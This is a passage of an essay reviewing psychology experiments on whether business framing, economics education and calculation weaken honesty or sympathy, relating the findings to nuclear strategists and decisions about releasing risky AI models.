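Rees, Tenbrunsel and Diekmann (2021), in *It's Just Business*, ran the experiment that the 94% and 44% figures seem to come from. They recruited 219 people online and showed most of them one of three commercials from the same technology company. One was about productivity at work, another showed a woman using technology to help children communicate, and the third showed people using phones socially. A control group saw no commercial. Everyone then divided an imaginary $87 with a recipient who knew only that the amount was between $5 and $90, and told the recipient how much there was to divide.

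People who saw the business commercial misstated the amount by $15.25 on average, compared with $5.76 for those who saw the ethical one, a modest effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. The averages for people who saw the social commercial ($19.25) and for those who saw no commercial ($16.09) did not differ significantly from the business group's. So the ethical commercial made people more honest, rather than the business commercial making them less honest. A sentence about civilian harm similarly restrained the language models in Chen and colleagues' study.

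Rees and colleagues suggest that a business frame has become most people's default, but the results are just as consistent with business thinking having no effect.

Their second experiment used pictures instead of commercials. They showed 202 students a stack of money, the Ten Commandments or a fish, and kept 179 in the analysis. The difference in lying between the money and Ten Commandments groups was not significant by the usual standard. Students who had seen the money did report thinking more about their own interests and less about the recipient's. They answered those questions after the game, though, so some may have been explaining a choice they had already made. The money group did not differ significantly from the fish group on any of these measures.

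In three further experiments, participants first wrote about how to make either a business decision or an ethical one, then got one of the prompts in the table. The figures are the average amounts by which they misstated the $87.

| Prompt before the game | After writing about a business decision | After writing about an ethical decision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **137 people** | | |
| None | $21.89 | $5.45 |
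| Compare the costs and benefits "to you" | $16.29 | $22.88 |
| **151 people** | | |
| Think how your decisions will affect you | $26.15 | $6.42 |
| Think how they will affect you and the recipient | $12.85 | $10.46 |
| **210 people** | | |
| Describe next Monday | $18.75 | $12.05 |
| Describe a Monday two years from now | $7.77 | $14.69 |

The cost–benefit prompt is the best evidence in these studies that calculation can crowd out moral concern. Among people who had been thinking about ethics, it raised the average misstatement from $5.45 to $22.88. It had no significant effect on people who had been thinking about business. But the prompt mentioned only costs and benefits to the participant, and a calculation that leaves out everyone else will naturally favour lying. Kahn's table did count other people, though only Americans.

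Selfishness can't be the whole explanation. In the next experiment, people who had written about ethics and then considered only how the decision would affect themselves misstated the amount by just $6.42. The words "cost–benefit analysis" may have made lying seem acceptable. Or the $22.88 may have been partly luck, since each average in that experiment came from only about 34 people.

In the last experiment, among participants who had written about business, those who imagined the distant future lied less. Psychologists use this exercise to make people think more abstractly, so the result complicates the common criticism that abstraction weakens moral attention. Cohn, for example, thought that abstraction helped defence analysts forget the victims of nuclear war. Thinking about principles and thinking about missile counts are both abstract, but they may have opposite effects.

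All three experiments found that the prompt's effect depended on the frame, with p-values of about .01, .03 and .04. A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this strong if there is no effect, and researchers usually require it to be below .05. Results this close to the limit, from samples this small, often don't hold up when someone repeats the study. Rees and colleagues also mention earlier experiments, left out of the paper, in which they looked for but did not find greater self-concern in a business frame.

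Larger studies using similar methods have failed to reproduce earlier results. In 2014 the Many Labs project, which repeated well-known psychology experiments in 36 samples with more than 6,000 people, found that pictures of money did not make people more supportive of the existing social system, as an earlier study had reported. In 2018, 25 laboratories with more than 5,000 participants repeated an experiment in which recalling the Ten Commandments had reduced cheating, and found no reduction. Neither project tested the effects of arithmetic, so they don't refute Wang, Zhong and Murnighan, but they are a good reason to wait for a large replication before believing that solving a few maths problems makes people dishonest.

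### Whether economics courses make students selfish

Years of learning to model people as self-interested might have a larger effect than a few minutes spent on a tutorial. In *Does Studying Economics Inhibit Cooperation?* (1993), Frank, Gilovich and Regan collected evidence that economists behave more selfishly than other people. In their own Prisoner's Dilemma experiment, economics students defected about 60% of the time and other students about 39%. They acknowledged that such a difference alone doesn't show that studying economics makes people selfish, because selfish people may be more likely to study it.

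One study surveyed students at the beginning and end of a term about whether they and other people would be honest, for example after finding a lost envelope of cash. Students taught by an economist who specialised in game theory became more cynical than those taught by one who studied development in Maoist China. This suggests that learning game theory may make students more cynical, but with only one teacher of each kind, the difference could be due to the teachers' personalities.

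Wang, Malhotra and Murnighan, in *Economics Education and Greed*, found that economics majors, and students who had taken several economics courses, kept more money in the Dictator Game. But people who care more about money might choose to take more of these courses.

Daniele Girardi, Samuel Bowles and colleagues later separated the effects of teaching from selection more carefully. They measured students' generosity before and after four different intermediate microeconomics courses and compared the changes with those of students who weren't taking economics. Whatever the course taught, they found no discernible effect on how selfish students were or how selfish they expected others to be. One course is a small part of an education, but this is better evidence than a comparison of majors, and it suggests that economics mostly attracts selfish students rather than making students selfish.

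Behaviour outside the laboratory may not show the same difference. In the 1990s Anthony Yezer and colleagues left addressed, stamped envelopes containing $10 in university classrooms. Students in economics classes returned 56% of them, compared with 31% in other classes.

### How listeners hear an argument from consequences

People who talk about costs and benefits may sound indifferent even if they care as much as anyone. Tamar Kreps and Benoît Monin tested this in five experiments published in 2014. In an article for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Kreps gives the example of two opponents of the death penalty. One objects that it is expensive and doesn't prevent crime, while the other says that nobody has the right to end another person's life. Participants read arguments of both kinds and rated how closely each speaker's view was tied to core moral values.

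Participants thought speakers who argued from consequences were less moral in their reasoning, less committed and less authentic than speakers who argued from rights and duties. In some cases, they rated speakers who gave no reason as more moral than those who argued from consequences. Kreps presents this last result as general, but according to the paper's abstract, which Lewis (2014) reprints in *The dark side*, it happened only "sometimes".

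Critics of the nuclear strategists often had only the strategists' words to go on. Kahn argued for shelters by estimating how many lives they would save. A reader who found such arguments amoral could conclude that Kahn had stopped caring, although the point of the estimate was to save lives. Readers could make the same mistake about an AI researcher who says that a year's delay would reduce the risk of extinction by one percentage point. This mistake can't explain all of the criticism, though. Newman objected to what Kahn's book implied about fighting a nuclear war, which a warmer tone would not have changed.

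Speakers may also choose their words knowing how they will sound. The psychologists Alex Van Zant and Don Moore had volunteers read policy proposals with either a moral or a practical justification. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It's the right thing to do*, the volunteers supported the policies more when the justification was moral, partly because they thought better of the leader. They were also less outraged if the leader later abandoned such a policy. This seems to conflict with a finding by Kreps. According to the David Eccles School of Business, where Kreps worked, leaders who took a moral stance and then changed their minds looked more hypocritical than leaders who had relied on economic arguments.

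Kreps advises speakers to avoid moral language if they may need to change their position later. An executive who says a safety policy is good for business may therefore still be paying attention to its moral side, but want to keep the option of dropping the policy.

### Feeling without numbers

Critics who want strategists to feel more also have to address evidence that feelings respond badly to scale. Paul Slovic, one of the researchers behind the surveys on bombing Iran, has studied this for decades. In a 1997 experiment, he and his colleagues found that people were more willing to provide aid that would save 4,500 lives in a refugee camp when the camp held 11,000 refugees than when it held 250,000. Those 4,500 people made up 41% of the smaller camp and under 2% of the larger one.

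Another experiment, which Slovic published with Deborah Small and George Loewenstein in 2007, gives some support to both sides. They gave participants $5 and the chance to donate some of it to relieve hunger in Africa. People who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average. People who read statistics about millions of hungry Africans gave $1.14. People who got both Rokia's story and the statistics gave $1.43, so adding the statistics to her story reduced donations.

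In a further version, participants first did simple calculations or answered questions about their feelings. Those who had calculated gave Rokia roughly half as much as those who had thought about feelings. Critics of calculation describe this kind of loss, and here it involves sympathy for a stranger in need, not just a temptation to cheat. But calculating hardly changed how much participants gave in response to the statistics about millions in need.

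Arithmetic alone did not correct the bias towards a single victim. The participants did a few unrelated sums and then followed whatever feelings remained, but the philosophical case for multiplying lives by probabilities is about how people should reason with large numbers. To test that method, researchers would have to ask participants to compare the number of people each donation could help.

### From small sums of money to extinction

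These experiments may apply more to AI executives than to analysts. In most of them, a participant could gain money at another person's expense. An AI founder with a large stake in the company is in that position when deciding whether to release a risky model. An analyst who estimates the probability of extinction usually gains nothing from choosing a worse outcome for the world, except perhaps career advancement.

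The participants' arithmetic was also on unrelated subjects. A GRE problem may push other people out of mind simply because it requires concentration on triangles, whereas a casualty estimate requires concentration on casualties. Jim Lipp felt sick when he calculated deaths from hydrogen bombs in Europe, a reaction that evidence about unrelated maths problems could not have predicted. However, the participants calculated for a few minutes, while strategists do it for years. Cohn's experience suggests that the effect could build up over time, though experts might equally learn to correct for it.

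Working for an organisation may add to the problem. In *How “Organization” Can Weaken the Norm of Reciprocity*, Belmi and Pfeffer (2015) used five experiments to study whether people feel less obliged to return a favour in an organisation than in a personal relationship, and linked the weaker sense of obligation to a calculating frame of mind. Organisations can also help, because a colleague may raise an objection that the person doing the calculation has missed, whereas participants in the Dictator Game decide alone.

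The game has limits even as a measure of ordinary generosity. The economist Julian Detemple found that players' perceptions of a money game affect how closely their behaviour in it matches their behaviour elsewhere. Rees and colleagues used imaginary money and argue that social expectations matter more than payment, but Brañas-Garza, Espín and Jorrat (2025), in *Paying £1(£5) or Nothing in Dictator Games*, report "unexpected differences" between paid and unpaid versions.

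Research on professionals is scarcer. Carnegie Mellon University describes a study of lawyers, who generally may not lie about important facts but often have wide latitude over whether to disclose them. According to the study, lawyers' choices depend on their moral character and how they frame the decision. This is some reason to think that framing matters outside a student laboratory but doesn't affect everyone equally. A closer test would give people who work on AI policy the same launch decision, with and without risk estimates, and have them write down everything they think matters before they choose.
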